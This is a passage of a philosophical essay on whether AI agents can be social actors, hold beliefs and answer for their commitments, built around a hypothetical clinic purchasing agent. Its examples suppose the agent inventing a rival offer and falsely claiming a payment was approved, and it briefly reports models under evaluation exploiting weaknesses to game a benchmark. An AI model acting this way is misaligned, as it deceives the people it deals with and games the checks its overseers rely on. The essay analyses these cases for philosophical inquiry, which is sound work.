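Teubner considers the idea that a machine communicates to be partly a fiction. Esposito asks whether a machine needs to understand anything to take part in communication. She compares the history of artificial intelligence with that of flight. People learned to fly only when they stopped building machines that flapped their wings, and algorithms became good communication partners only when programmers stopped trying to reproduce human thought. For instance, programs could translate Chinese though neither they nor their programmers knew the language. She proposes to call this "artificial communication". Her later book, *Artificial Communication*, argues that if machines contribute to social intelligence, it is because we have learned to communicate with them, not because they have learned to think like us.

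Esposito wrote her 2017 article before today's language models, and it is less obvious now that machines understand nothing. But her argument doesn't need that claim, because if communication doesn't depend on what the sender thinks, it can take place whether or not the sender understands.

But not everything that gives us information communicates with us. We get the time from a watch, but we don't get angry with it for being late or wonder what it means by that. Esposito thinks the difference lies in double contingency, and gives the example of Luhmann's card file, a box he filled with cross-referenced notes over several decades. When he consulted it, the links could lead him to combinations of ideas he had never stored there, and he wrote, partly as a joke, about the box as a partner in communication. Esposito takes the joke seriously, because the box's responses to his particular questions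 surprised him. But she adds that it was presumably a partner only for Luhmann. Scholars who consult the cards today are communicating with Luhmann through the box.

We might similarly say that the supplier is communicating with the manager through the agent, although the manager didn't write the agent's records as Luhmann wrote his cards. The agent compiled them itself. If it writes to the supplier, "You accepted less in March," the manager can't be the source of this remark in the way that Luhmann is the source of his cards, because she knows nothing about March. Esposito observes that, with algorithms, it seems nobody need ever have had the information in mind. Autonomous knowledge therefore makes it harder to attribute a machine's messages to a human behind it. We can still attribute them to the clinic, though, since organisations often issue statements that no single member of staff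 thought of.

Esposito thinks that in the simplest cases a machine only reflects people's own unpredictability back at them in an altered form, which she calls "virtual contingency". Learning algorithms go further, using what people do on the web to develop their own unpredictability. She leaves open whether dealing with them is communication in Luhmann's sense or needs a new concept.

Esposito's caution seems wise, because a definition of communication that starts from the receiver is broad. She says that if a man waves away a fly and a stranger takes it for a greeting, communication has taken place. She thinks such mistakes must be exceptions, since people would struggle to coordinate if they were common. Even so, the man didn't greet anyone. Likewise, even if the agent's messages are communications, we can still ask whether the agent did what the supplier thinks it did.

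### Standing that begins with relations

Luhmann, Teubner and Esposito describe how society works. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel also begin with relations, but they ask mainly what we morally owe to machines. Their view therefore bears less directly on whether a machine can owe duties or answer for what it does.

The usual way to decide whether something deserves moral concern is to choose a property that matters, such as consciousness, and then find out whether the thing has it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel object that philosophers disagree about which property matters and how to define it, and that we can't directly observe the most popular candidates in anyone but ourselves. They also argue that people don't usually form moral ties this way. For example, a family that takes in a stray dog and names it soon feels bound to look after it, without first settling what dogs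 can feel.

Coeckelbergh therefore thinks that moral standing grows out of relations, including how people talk about other beings and live with them. Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we have to respond to another before we know what kind of being it is. On this approach, we would begin with the supplier's two years of dealings with the purchasing agent, rather than a test for consciousness, and ask what response those dealings call for.

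The approach is persuasive about how people come to feel obligations, but it is less clear how we could use it to judge which of these feelings are right. The supplier may think she owes the agent honesty, while the manager regards it as office equipment. Both have dealt with it for two years, so we can't decide who is right by pointing to their relations with it.

### The objection from wrongful exclusion

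Societies have often refused to recognise people they should have recognised. Teubner mentions slaves and women as examples of how the attribution of action has changed over time, and both examples are a problem for any theory that makes standing depend on recognition. If a person has standing only when others grant it, then a society that granted none to enslaved people did not overlook anything. But abolitionists said that enslaved people already had a claim to be treated as persons, and that slave owners were violating it.

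The same history shows why we need to distinguish the three claims about actors. Slave owners gave orders to enslaved people, bargained with them and blamed them, and courts in the American South punished them for crimes. Enslaved people were treated as actors and certainly functioned as actors, but the law denied them the standing they were owed. Similarly, for much of the nineteenth century a married woman in England generally couldn't make a contract in her own name, though she might bargain in the market every week.

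Luhmann and Teubner can reply that they are explaining how societies admit and exclude actors, not saying whom they ought to admit. Teubner's idea that each part of society has its own criteria helps describe the married woman, who was an actor in the market but hardly one in contract law. This reply defends the theory as sociology, but it also means we can't use the theory to show what standing a machine should have.

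The objection also creates some difficulty for the claim that attribution determines who functions as an actor. Suppose an enslaved man quietly slows his work to protect an exhausted friend, and his overseer blames the delay on the heat. Nobody has attributed an action to him, but by Weber's definition he has clearly acted socially, since he adjusted his work for someone else's sake. A Luhmannian could say that he acted but that his action never entered communication. That is reasonable, but it concedes that an action can occur before anyone attributes it.

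Defenders of the relational view might reply that those who excluded women and slaves often appealed to properties too, claiming, for example, that women and slaves lacked reason. If we make respect wait for proof that someone has the right property, the powerful can always ask for more proof. This is a fair warning, but people can manipulate relations too. A slave owner could keep his distance from the people who worked his fields and say he had no relation with them that called for a response. To say he was wrong, we need to point to something about them that he ignored, such as their suffering.

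A society can also be wrong to treat something as an actor. The court at Autun gave the rats a lawyer, but it couldn't make them understand a summons. Teubner's theory can explain what was missing. He denies that persons are fairy tales, and Langford reports that he elsewhere describes the legal person as a fiction that is nonetheless real. One reason persons are real is that an address connects society to something outside it that reacts to communication. The purchasing agent reacts to what suppliers write to it, but the rats did not react to the court's summons and kept eating barley.

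If a society can make a machine an actor by treating it as one, it can do so only when the machine is able to do what actors do. A football team can make anyone its goalkeeper by putting her in goal, but that won't make her able to stop the ball. Suppliers can make the purchasing agent a bargaining partner by treating it as one, because it can already do what bargaining partners do. They couldn't do this with the clinic's store cupboard, because it can't bargain.

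### Who gains from calling a model an agent?

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, agree that agency depends on relations, but see this as a reason to be suspicious of AI companies. They draw on the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means being able to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others may praise or blame the behaviour and treat it as something one had a right or duty to do.

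By this standard, computer scientists have mostly described only half of agency. Timaite and Castelle examined six influential definitions of an agent from mid-1990s AI research. All six included control over behaviour, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any element of accountability. They find the same gap in recent talk of models with "increasing agency", which treats agency as something a model can have by itself, in varying degrees.

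They argue that this way of talking is convenient for the companies that make the models. If the public comes to see a model as an agent, it may blame the model for a failure instead of the company. Timaite and Castelle use the phrase "agency washing" for the risk that companies would avoid liability if the law made their products legal persons. If the purchasing agent invented a rival offer, for example, the software company might deny responsibility by saying that the agent had decided to lie.

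The worry is reasonable, but it concerns the effects of calling models agents, and a description can be true even if it is convenient for someone. Timaite and Castelle show that companies have a motive to shift blame, but not that they have succeeded. One study they cite even suggests that when a robot does harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable. Blaming one actor also doesn't have to excuse another. When an employee lies to a customer, for example, we can blame her and still expect her employer to pay.

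Timaite and Castelle's argument also contains a tension. If agency is only a matter of how people treat something, then a company that persuaded everyone to treat its model as an agent would have made it one, and would not have deceived anyone. They can answer that calling a product an agent in an advertisement is not enough. On their account, talk of AI agency will make sense only when people consistently hold these systems accountable, or the law does.

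They suggest testing how far we are from such a practice by asking whether you would blame an AI agent for a failure, whether you think it could truly answer for what it did, and whether you would give it a present and expect one in return. They say that blaming today's models seems pointless because the models can't learn continually. This is less true of the purchasing agent. Its model's weights don't change, but if a supplier complains about the invented offer, the agent can record the complaint and stop inventing offers when it deals with her. Her complaint would then have a point, though it could have the same effect on an agent that didn't care about being blamed. The question about presents is harder for the agent, because even if it might send the supplier a Christmas hamper, she would probably thank the clinic instead of the agent.

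Timaite and Castelle want regulators to decide which systems may act as agents and on what terms. They draw partly on the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who write about the "social licensing" of agency. Timaite and Castelle point out that California has both granted and revoked such a licence for self-driving cars. It is better for regulators to decide this than advertisers, because a public body can insist that somebody remains answerable. But a regulator also needs grounds for its decisions. If it revokes a licence because the cars fail to detect pedestrians, it relies on a fact about the cars that would be true however people treated them.

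## Does a social actor need a mind?

Many philosophers think we have to examine a thing to find out whether it acts, just as a regulator has to examine a self-driving car to find out whether it detects pedestrians. Even if a whole village agreed that the wind slammed a door out of spite, the wind would not have acted, because it has no desires or beliefs.

The usual explanation for this is the standard theory of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action calls possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action. On this theory, a buyer orders gloves early because she wants to keep the clinic from running out and believes that the supplier is slow. This desire and belief give her a reason to order today and also lead her to do it.

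For someone to act on purpose, her desires and beliefs have to cause her movement in the right way. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such cases are the most serious problem for the standard theory of action, because it is hard to say in general what the right way is.

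Suppose, likewise, that the purchasing agent's notes about the glove firm grow so long that the software crashes and sends an order twice. The notes caused the second order, but only through a fault. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong similarly distinguishes output that a system produces through learning from output that results from a glitch. He adds that this distinction doesn't show that the system is active in any substantial sense. We first need to know whether it can act at all, a question that philosophers have mostly skipped because they began with healthy adults.

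The argument against machines is that actions require beliefs and desires, and machines have neither, so they never act. On a milder version, we can say that a machine has beliefs as long as we don't mean it literally. The philosopher John Searle thought that a computer's states are about things only because people interpret them that way, just as a street map is about Paris only because people drew it and read it as a map of Paris. On his view, the agent's note that the glove firm is slow is no more a belief than the same words on a scrap of paper.

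### Three requirements

Someone who says that a machine has no mind may mean that it doesn't represent the world, that it has no goals, or that it isn't conscious. These are different claims. A street map represents a town but has no goals. A bacterium swimming towards sugar has a goal of sorts, though it may represent nothing. Someone dozing in the sun can be conscious of the warmth without pursuing a goal.

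Writers often move between these requirements without saying so. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, quote the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who defines an agent as something whose intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, can directly cause what it does. He also says that agency seems to presuppose consciousness. His definition requires only states that represent the world or aim at changing it, so it requires consciousness only if nothing can have such states without being conscious. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument.

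### Beliefs in a text file

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask what the main theories of belief and desire imply about agents built on language models. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory that includes its job, relationships and goals. The software records what the agent observes in a "memory stream", and the language model picks out important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One agent, whose backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party and worked their answers into its plans.

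According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidates for beliefs in such an agent are sentences in its memory stream, and the best candidates for desires are sentences beginning "You desire that". Most theories require more than a stored sentence. Dispositionalists hold that to believe a supplier is slow is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if the supplier were slow. If the purchasing agent had a note saying the supplier was slow but always ordered at the last minute, a dispositionalist would say it didn't believe the note. Because the note does lead it to order early and so avoid running out, on this view it has the belief.

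Representationalists require more, since they think beliefs depend on what happens inside the believer. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents can have beliefs and desires on nearly all the theories they examine, including representationalism. The purchasing agent has much the same design as the agents in Smallville, so it meets the first two requirements on most theories.

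This also weakens the comparison with a scrap of paper. The note's words get their meaning from English speakers, but so do the words people often think in. Nobody at the clinic has read the note, so how people there interpret it can't explain why the gloves arrive on time. Searle could answer that the agent still doesn't understand the words. If understanding means using them appropriately in new situations, the agent has a good deal of it. If it means something more, such as a conscious grasp of what lateness is, the objection is about the third requirement.

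On the standard theory, it matters what the agent knows. Ordering early made good sense because of a belief that the manager never had. If that belief explains the order, we have reason to credit the order to whatever holds the belief. Someone who considers the agent a tool could object that ordering early was still the manager's own action, though she didn't intend it, just as you might alert a burglar by turning on the light. But alerting the burglar was an accident, while the early order made sense given the belief.

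This supports the bridging premise better than either Latour or Teubner could. Still, the standard theory doesn't require the agent's knowledge to be its own. If the manager had typed the same note into a fresh copy of the agent, the copy could have acted on it just as intentionally. The origin of the knowledge matters because it affects whether we can credit the action to the manager instead.

### Must an actor be conscious?

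Some theories tie belief or desire to experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something includes being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise when it turns out to be false. If the purchasing agent feels nothing, it would be a borderline believer on his view, since it has the other dispositions. On the stricter hedonic theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. An agent without feelings would therefore want nothing, and on the standard theory it would never act.

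Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find both views less plausible than the alternatives. We can imagine someone who keeps a promise out of duty, though keeping it gives her no pleasure. And if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that they had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious.

The first example is good evidence against the hedonic theory. The second is weaker, because we can be sure of something without being sure of what it depends on. People knew for centuries that plants needed sunlight without knowing that they needed photosynthesis. But the second example does show that we ordinarily apply the word "belief" without first settling questions about experience. And if actors must be conscious, the glove supplier may never find out whether she has been dealing with an actor.

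### Dennett's stance

Daniel Dennett's view of belief makes the question easier to test. In principle, you could use the billions of numbers in the model to calculate when the purchasing agent will next order gloves, but it is far easier to predict this by assuming that the agent wants to avoid a shortage and thinks the supplier is slow. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, and he counts anything whose behaviour we can "usefully and voluminously" predict this way as an intentional system.

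Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that Dennett avoids attributing beliefs to thermometers by requiring that talk of beliefs explain a thing *better* than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. We gain nothing by saying that a thermometer thinks it is cold. But saying that the purchasing agent thinks the glove firm is slow helps a lot, since it also lets us predict that the agent will turn down the firm's offer of next-day delivery.

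List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, is sympathetic to this approach but thinks it makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer. He asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent. We might then treat a successful explanation as evidence of agency rather than as what makes something an agent. The pattern that the explanation picks out seems real. Someone who calculated the agent's every output from its weights, without attributing beliefs to it, would miss that it would have ordered early from any supplier it thought was slow, however its notes were worded.

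In List's view, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, can choose between alternatives and has causal control over its actions, meaning that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. We could test the purchasing agent for causal control by deleting the note and seeing whether it still ordered early. If it stopped, the note made the difference. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the agent can say why she did it. If we asked the purchasing agent, it would probably mention the late deliveries, but we shouldn't rely on its answer because language models can make up plausible reasons afterwards.

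List argues that a mechanical make-up doesn't rule out free will, though he doesn't try to settle whether any current AI system has it. He quotes Dennett's remark that a human being is an assemblage of about a hundred trillion cells, each a "mindless mechanism". If people can choose although their cells can't, the fact that a machine consists of simple operations doesn't show that it never chooses. This is a good reply to people who say that the agent is "only" software, but it doesn't show that a particular piece of software can choose as people do.

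### Choosing a level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, want to avoid questions about minds altogether. They propose three criteria for being an agent:

- **Interactivity:** it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

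Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features we choose to observe. Symons and Abumusab use Floridi's example of wine, which can be described correctly in different ways for different purposes. Someone judging a wine attends to its taste, while someone ordering it needs to know the maker, the vintage and the price.

The glove supplier sees only the purchasing agent's messages and orders. At this level of abstraction, the agent is interactive because it answers her, autonomous because it sometimes writes first, and adaptable because it bargains differently after catching her bluffing. A technician who can see the code might find that a timer prompts the agent to write, and that the program's rules never change because the agent just reads new notes each time. At the technician's level, it would then be neither autonomous nor adaptable,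 and so not an agent.

This is a more precise version of the earlier problem with Teubner's theory, which made the agent an actor for people who couldn't predict it. Floridi and Sanders can reply that the supplier has chosen the right level for someone who wants to do business. That seems fair, but we need a reason to prefer one level when people's purposes conflict. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents, so the method doesn't favour either side.

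Many things also meet the criteria. To anyone watching the lifts, a lift controller that learns when an office fills up is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Floridi and Sanders would also call it morally good or bad according to whether its actions stay within a set threshold, since they separate morality from responsibility. On their view, the purchasing agent would be morally bad if it invented a rival offer and the threshold excluded lying, but this would leave open whether anyone could hold it responsible. Meeting the criteria shows at most that something is an agent, not that it is a *social* one.

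### Agency in several dimensions

Symons and Abumusab deal with this better because they distinguish kinds of agency as well as degrees. They criticise what they call the threshold model, on which a thing is an agent only if it has a fixed set of abilities, usually those of an adult human. They point out that a young child who grabs a toy acts intentionally, though she may not understand the consequences. They are equally critical of engineers who count anything that affects its surroundings as an agent.

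A self-driving car may be good at controlling its movements but poor at dealing with people. When an ambulance needs to get through a narrow street, pedestrians in Lisbon might expect a car to mount the pavement, while pedestrians in San Francisco might find this alarming. A car that couldn't learn such expectations would have little social agency, however well it drove. Symons and Abumusab argue that before we can say how far to blame the driver or the developers, we need to know which decisions the car's software made and how well it could make them, a step we skip if we simply declare that the car isn't an agent.

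Symons and Abumusab take three conditions for minimal agency from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. The agent must be distinguishable from its environment, must itself be a source of activity in that environment, and must regulate that activity by some norm. A bird adjusts its wings to change its path through the air, whereas a cloud just drifts. Symons and Abumusab think chatbots meet these conditions in conversation, because a chatbot is distinguishable from the person it talks to, shapes the conversation, and follows rules, such as the 23 that governed DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow.

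The clinic's purchasing agent meets these conditions more clearly than a chatbot does. One chatbot model may hold thousands of conversations at once, so it is hard to say who the other speaker is in any of them, but the purchasing agent has a continuing record that distinguishes it from other copies. It also starts exchanges with suppliers and keeps to the clinic's spending rules. The lift controller regulates its own activity too, but it has almost no social agency because it doesn't respond to anyone's words or expectations.

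Symons and Abumusab accept that we still need a threshold for moral responsibility, since an agent either is or isn't responsible for what it did. We may also need a threshold for social actors when something depends on whether an agent is one, such as whether an agreement binds it. Any sensible threshold would have to start from what the agent can do, which we learn by studying the dimensions separately.

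### The argument from living systems

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde would not have accepted this use of their conditions. Symons and Abumusab write that minimal agency is not restricted to living organisms, but the 2009 account, discussed earlier, requires metabolism and so excludes artificial systems.

There is a serious argument for the requirement. A bacterium dies unless it keeps taking in food and rebuilding itself. Its activity can therefore go well or badly *for the bacterium*, which gives it the goal of continuing to exist without anyone having to assign it. If the purchasing agent orders too few gloves, the nurses run out, but nothing goes wrong for the agent. On this view, it has no goals of its own and so is not an agent at all, however well it represents its suppliers. Popa also said that AI systems get their goals from people, and this argument explains why organisms don't.

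Suppose, though, that the clinic made the agent pay for its own computing out of the discounts it won, and shut it down if it couldn't. The agent would then have to do its work well to keep running. A defender of the argument could reply that the agent still wouldn't be making and repairing its own parts, as a cell does, but it is hard to see why that should affect whether it was trying to get a discount. It might affect whether we should care if the agent succeeded, which is a question about moral concern.

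People's goals also go well beyond staying alive. A hunger striker's refusal to eat is fully intentional and social, even though it denies her metabolism what it needs. Perhaps only living things could have developed goals, but that wouldn't show that only living things can have them. Metabolism also can't be what makes something a *social* actor, since bacteria metabolize and most of what they do has nothing to do with promises or prices. And if every agent has to be a living body, companies can't be agents either.

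### A judgment that no member holds

Weber would have been willing to exclude companies. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that we should include them, because a group can reach judgments that its members don't hold. Suppose three people sit on the clinic's purchasing committee. Before voting, they agree to change glove suppliers only if the present supplier is often late, its rival is reliable and the clinic can afford the rival's prices.

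| | Present supplier is often late | Rival is reliable | Rival is affordable | Change supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee's answers are inconsistent, even though each member's are consistent. It has accepted each of the three conditions by two votes to one but unanimously rejected the conclusion that follows from them. One solution is to vote only on the conditions and accept whatever follows. The committee will then decide to change supplier, and can give its reasons, though every member thinks it should not change.

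A follower of Weber could correctly say that this "judgment" is just the result of a rule that three people agreed to follow. But if the rival firm wants to know whether to expect an order, it needs to know what the committee has concluded, and asking the members for their own opinions would mislead it. As Laukyte explains, List and Pettit think that a group's attitudes depend entirely on those of its members, and that the group has no separate mind. Even so, we can't always work out a group's attitude on a question by finding out what most members think about it.

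List and Pettit count something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it to change them, and the ability to act on both. The committee and the purchasing agent both qualify. The purchasing agent has records of late deliveries, aims to keep the clinic supplied with gloves, and places orders accordingly. Neither needs to be conscious itself to count as an agent under this definition.

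### Machines without members

Laukyte argues that we should grant artificial agents recognition similar to what we grant groups, including rights suited to their abilities, if they meet the same conditions. They must be rational, interact with other agents, be fit to be held responsible, and be able to take part in a system of mutual obligations. Refusing it to machines that meet these conditions just because they aren't human would be inconsistent, since groups aren't human beings either. Laukyte notes that List and Pettit themselves seemed to reject the parallel, having compared groups with a very simple robot. According to Symons and Abumusab, however, List argued in 2021 that AI systems are agents by comparing them with groups.

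The purchasing agent meets Laukyte's first two conditions. The others are harder to meet, because being responsible requires the ability to judge right and wrong, and List and Pettit say that groups have this ability through their members. If a supplier complains that the clinic lied to her, Ada or Ben can see that the complaint is fair and get the committee to apologise. Laukyte acknowledges that a machine has no members who could do this for it.

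Laukyte replies that robots could learn to behave well by observing people, and that nothing in principle prevents a machine from reasoning about right and wrong for itself. This was speculative in 2017, but a purchasing agent built on a current language model can explain why inventing a rival offer is wrong and apply the same principle to a case nobody has described to it. This ability is at least part of what Ada contributes to the committee. But Ada may also feel ashamed of lying, or worry about what suppliers think of her, and these feelings help her keep to the norm when breaking it would save money. We don't know whether anything similar helps the agent do so.

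Using groups to show that agents needn't be conscious raises another problem. The committee has no feelings of its own, but its three members do, and every company we know of includes conscious people. Someone who agrees with Himma could say that the committee has beliefs only because its members have them. So the analogy shows that an agent's judgments need not match those of any conscious being, but not that an agent could exist without any conscious beings involved.

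In another respect, the purchasing agent has a better claim than the committee to judgments of its own. Each reason for changing supplier is believed by someone on the committee, even though nobody believes the conclusion. But when the purchasing agent orders early because the glove firm is slow, no human at the clinic believes even the reason.

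## Can an artificial agent answer for what it says and does?

If nobody at the clinic believes that the glove firm is slow, only the purchasing agent can explain the early order when the firm asks about it. But explaining an action is different from answering for it. A flight recorder helps to explain a crash, but no one thinks it answers for the crash. Someone who answers for an action accepts that others may question it, that her explanation may not be good enough, and that she may then have to put something right.

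Many philosophers think that to be a full member of a normative order is to be answerable to others for what you say and do. A lift that never carries more than eight people conforms to the safety rules, but if it carried twelve, the inspector would complain to the building's owner. On this view, a norm binds you only if others can rightly complain to you when you break it. An artificial purchasing agent might therefore have beliefs and goals, and act on them, without being a full member.

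### The space of reasons

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars wrote in 1956 that when we call someone's state knowledge, we are placing it in the "space of reasons", the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing it. Robert Brandom later built a theory of language on this idea. In his theory, a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, which others may challenge, and claims to be entitled to it. She also allows her listeners to rely on what she said and to refer anyone who doubts it back to her. Speakers keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements.

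*Aliens in the Space of Reasons?* (Heinrichs and Knell, 2021) gives an example. Alice says that it will rain this afternoon. Bob asks how she knows, and she mentions the weather forecast. He points out that forecasts are sometimes wrong, so she adds that a satellite picture showed rain clouds moving their way. Bob can now tell Carol that they should cancel the barbecue and, if she asks why, say that Alice told him about the rain. Alice may not have known about the barbecue, but Bob has combined her commitment with one of his own.

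### "We will pay on Friday"

Suppose the glove supplier asks when the clinic will settle her invoice, and the purchasing agent replies, "We will pay on Friday." The score might develop as follows:

1. The supplier takes the clinic to have committed itself to paying by Friday. "We" means the clinic, which owes the money anyway, and the agent has no money of its own.
2. She relies on the claim by telling her driver that he will get his overtime on Monday. If he asks how she knows, she can say that the clinic's buyer told her.
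3. She remembers that the last payment was late, and asks what is different this time. The agent answers that the manager has approved the payment.
4. Friday passes without any money arriving, and it turns out that the manager had approved nothing.

The supplier can now complain that the clinic hasn't paid her and that somebody told her something they weren't entitled to say. If a human bookkeeper had written the email, the clinic would owe the money, and the bookkeeper would have to explain herself because she had given her own word as well as the clinic's. Suppliers would also trust her word less in future. With the purchasing agent, the clinic still owes the money, but people dispute whether the agent can take on the bookkeeper's share of the responsibility or the clinic has to answer for everything.

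The agent does some of what a scorekeeper does. If the supplier promises to deliver on Tuesday, the agent can record the promise, follow up with her on Wednesday if the delivery hasn't arrived, and rely less on her word next time. It can also keep track of its own promises, as long as it saves them. Its own knowledge lets it defend what it writes about past dealings, which nobody else at the clinic can do. But a sceptic can say that the agent is only a very good ledger, which people use to keep score of one another.

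### Aliens or tools?

Heinrichs and Knell wrote before people could dispute an invoice with software. Their examples are a shopping site's recommendations, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and a system that matched 21 dermatologists at classifying skin lesions. These systems seem to make claims, such as "You will like this book", and we use those claims in our own reasoning. But you mostly can't ask a shopping site why it recommended a novel, or tell it afterwards that you hated it, as you could with a bookseller. Such systems can seem like aliens who have entered the space of reasons and are ignoring its rules.

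Heinrichs and Knell reject this impression. They argue that the systems aren't in the space of reasons, because they can't undertake commitments. The systems are sophisticated tools, like a thermometer, which we also describe as "saying" that it is 21.8 degrees. Heinrichs and Knell add that anyone who was in the space of reasons couldn't be completely alien to us. The burden therefore falls on users. A doctor who bases a diagnosis on a system that nobody can check can offer a patient who asks for reasons little beyond the system's past record. Heinrichs and Knell suggest that if she has to rely on the system blindly, perhaps she shouldn't treat its output as evidence.

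The comparison with the bookseller is out of date, because the purchasing agent can answer questions, give reasons and withdraw a claim. The remaining objection is that it can't undertake a commitment. Heinrichs and Knell say they don't know which ability it would need for that, but they suggest self-consciousness, reflection and felt experience as candidates. Brandom seems to have been more liberal. They report that he found the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, quite appropriate, and that in his theory people can take up normative attitudes simply by sanctioning one another. By that standard, an agent that trusts a supplier less after she breaks a promise has begun to take up such attitudes. Heinrichs and Knell object that much conversation is only pleasantries, not an exchange of reasons, which is true, but an argument about who approved a payment is an exchange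 of reasons.

### Asymmetric communication

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also builds on Brandom, but thinks that what machines lack isn't an ability. He accepts from Luhmann and Esposito that a machine's output can enter communication without any understanding behind it. But they don't explain what makes one output justified and another not. His answer is that when a person and a language model communicate, the person does all the scorekeeping. Three conditions define this asymmetry:

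- **Correctness:** only the receiver, who is human, enforces standards of correctness, and those standards come from practices in which the model has no part.
- **Accountability:** only people bear commitments. If someone acts on an output, the consequences fall on those who endorsed and deployed it.
- **Uptake:** an output has practical standing only if people take it up. One that nobody reads has none, and one that somebody reads and rejects counts only as a rejected move.

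Fenoglio draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to argue that no increase in capability could remove these conditions. A calculator can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because a community that teaches, checks and corrects people's sums settles what counts as going on correctly, and nothing about the calculator on its own does. Having a commitment therefore means occupying a position among others who can challenge you, sanction you and stop taking your word. No performance test could show that a machine occupies this position, just as no law exam could show that someone is a judge, though more capable models make this easier to forget.

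Fenoglio applies the same reasoning to agents, which he describes as carrying out delegated human agency. In an incident that OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face made public in July 2026, models under evaluation exploited a chain of unforeseen weaknesses to do well on a benchmark. Fenoglio calls this unsupervised execution, not autonomy, because people had set the objective and the permissions. In his view, people remained accountable for the breach even though the models had acted beyond human control.

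Fenoglio's case rests mainly on accountability, because some of the conditions separate people from machines less well than he suggests. If the manager writes a letter that nobody opens, her letter has no standing either. And the human isn't always the receiver. If the supplier bills the clinic for twelve boxes and the agent replies that only ten arrived, the agent is checking her claim against a standard. Fenoglio could say that the correction counts only once she accepts it, but the same would be true of a bookkeeper's correction. He also holds that an exchange between two agents has no communicative standing unless a person eventually reads it or acts on it. But a supplier who bought an agent so that she wouldn't have to read such exchanges would expect them to have standing anyway.

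### Could an institution change the agent's position?

Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems "embedded in future institutional arrangements" could ever occupy the position he describes. He rules out only that a machine could reach that position on its own. Does this weaken his claim that the asymmetry is structural?

The asymmetry between people and machines could be structural without being permanent, if "structural" means only that a machine can't change its position by becoming more capable. A law student can't become a judge just by studying harder, but a parliament could change who may be one. The rule that stopped married women in England from making contracts was structural in this sense, and Parliament abolished it. Fenoglio also makes the stronger claim that the asymmetry follows from what it takes to participate in a language game. If new institutions could admit a machine,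 then part of what keeps it out today is the way we have set up existing ones.

Capability also matters more than Fenoglio allows. No institution could make the clinic's store cupboard answerable, because the cupboard can't respond to a complaint. Before letting a machine answer for its promises, a sensible institution would want to know whether the machine could understand a challenge, give its actual reasons and change what it does. These abilities alone wouldn't make an agent answerable, but they would remove one good reason for refusing it that position.

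Fenoglio sometimes argues from what machines are like inside. He says that a model trained on people's preferences can't have taken in the reasons for them, because there is "nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". His argument is stronger without this claim, because research on the inner workings of models could count against it, whereas no such research could count against a claim about the model's position. He is right that we can't infer normative standing from fluent performance and that people now answer for what the purchasing agent does, but neither point shows that people must always do so.

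### Resentment and demands

Philosophers who write about blame say more about what the agent would have to be able to do. P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) describes what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which we have in response to the good or ill will that others show us. We usually suspend these attitudes towards a very young child or someone with severe delusions, and think instead about how to manage, treat or train the person. Strawson called this the objective attitude. A supplier takes it towards the agent if she only wonders how to word her emails so that it will pay on time, but she is treating the agent as a participant if she resents it for misleading her.

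In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall asks what such a complaint presupposes. He imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You could point out that you are in pain, which gives him a reason to move, and anyone else who could relieve your pain would have the same reason to help. Or you could demand that he get off, which assumes that you have the authority to demand it and that he is accountable to you. The demand makes sense only if he can recognise your authority and hold himself to what you demand.

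Suppose the supplier tells the purchasing agent that it had no right to invent an approval. On Darwall's account, she needs the agent to recognise that she was entitled to the truth, not just that false promises lead to complaints. Semler, a philosopher who defends the possibility of artificial moral agents, draws a similar distinction between acting from morality and merely acting in accordance with it. We could partly test for this recognition by checking whether the agent is honest with suppliers who will never discover a lie, since an agent that had learned only to avoid complaints would have no reason to be. Passing wouldn't prove that the agent recognised the supplier's authority, because its makers might simply have trained it never to lie, but failing would be good evidence that it didn't recognise that authority.

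### What would blame or punishment achieve?

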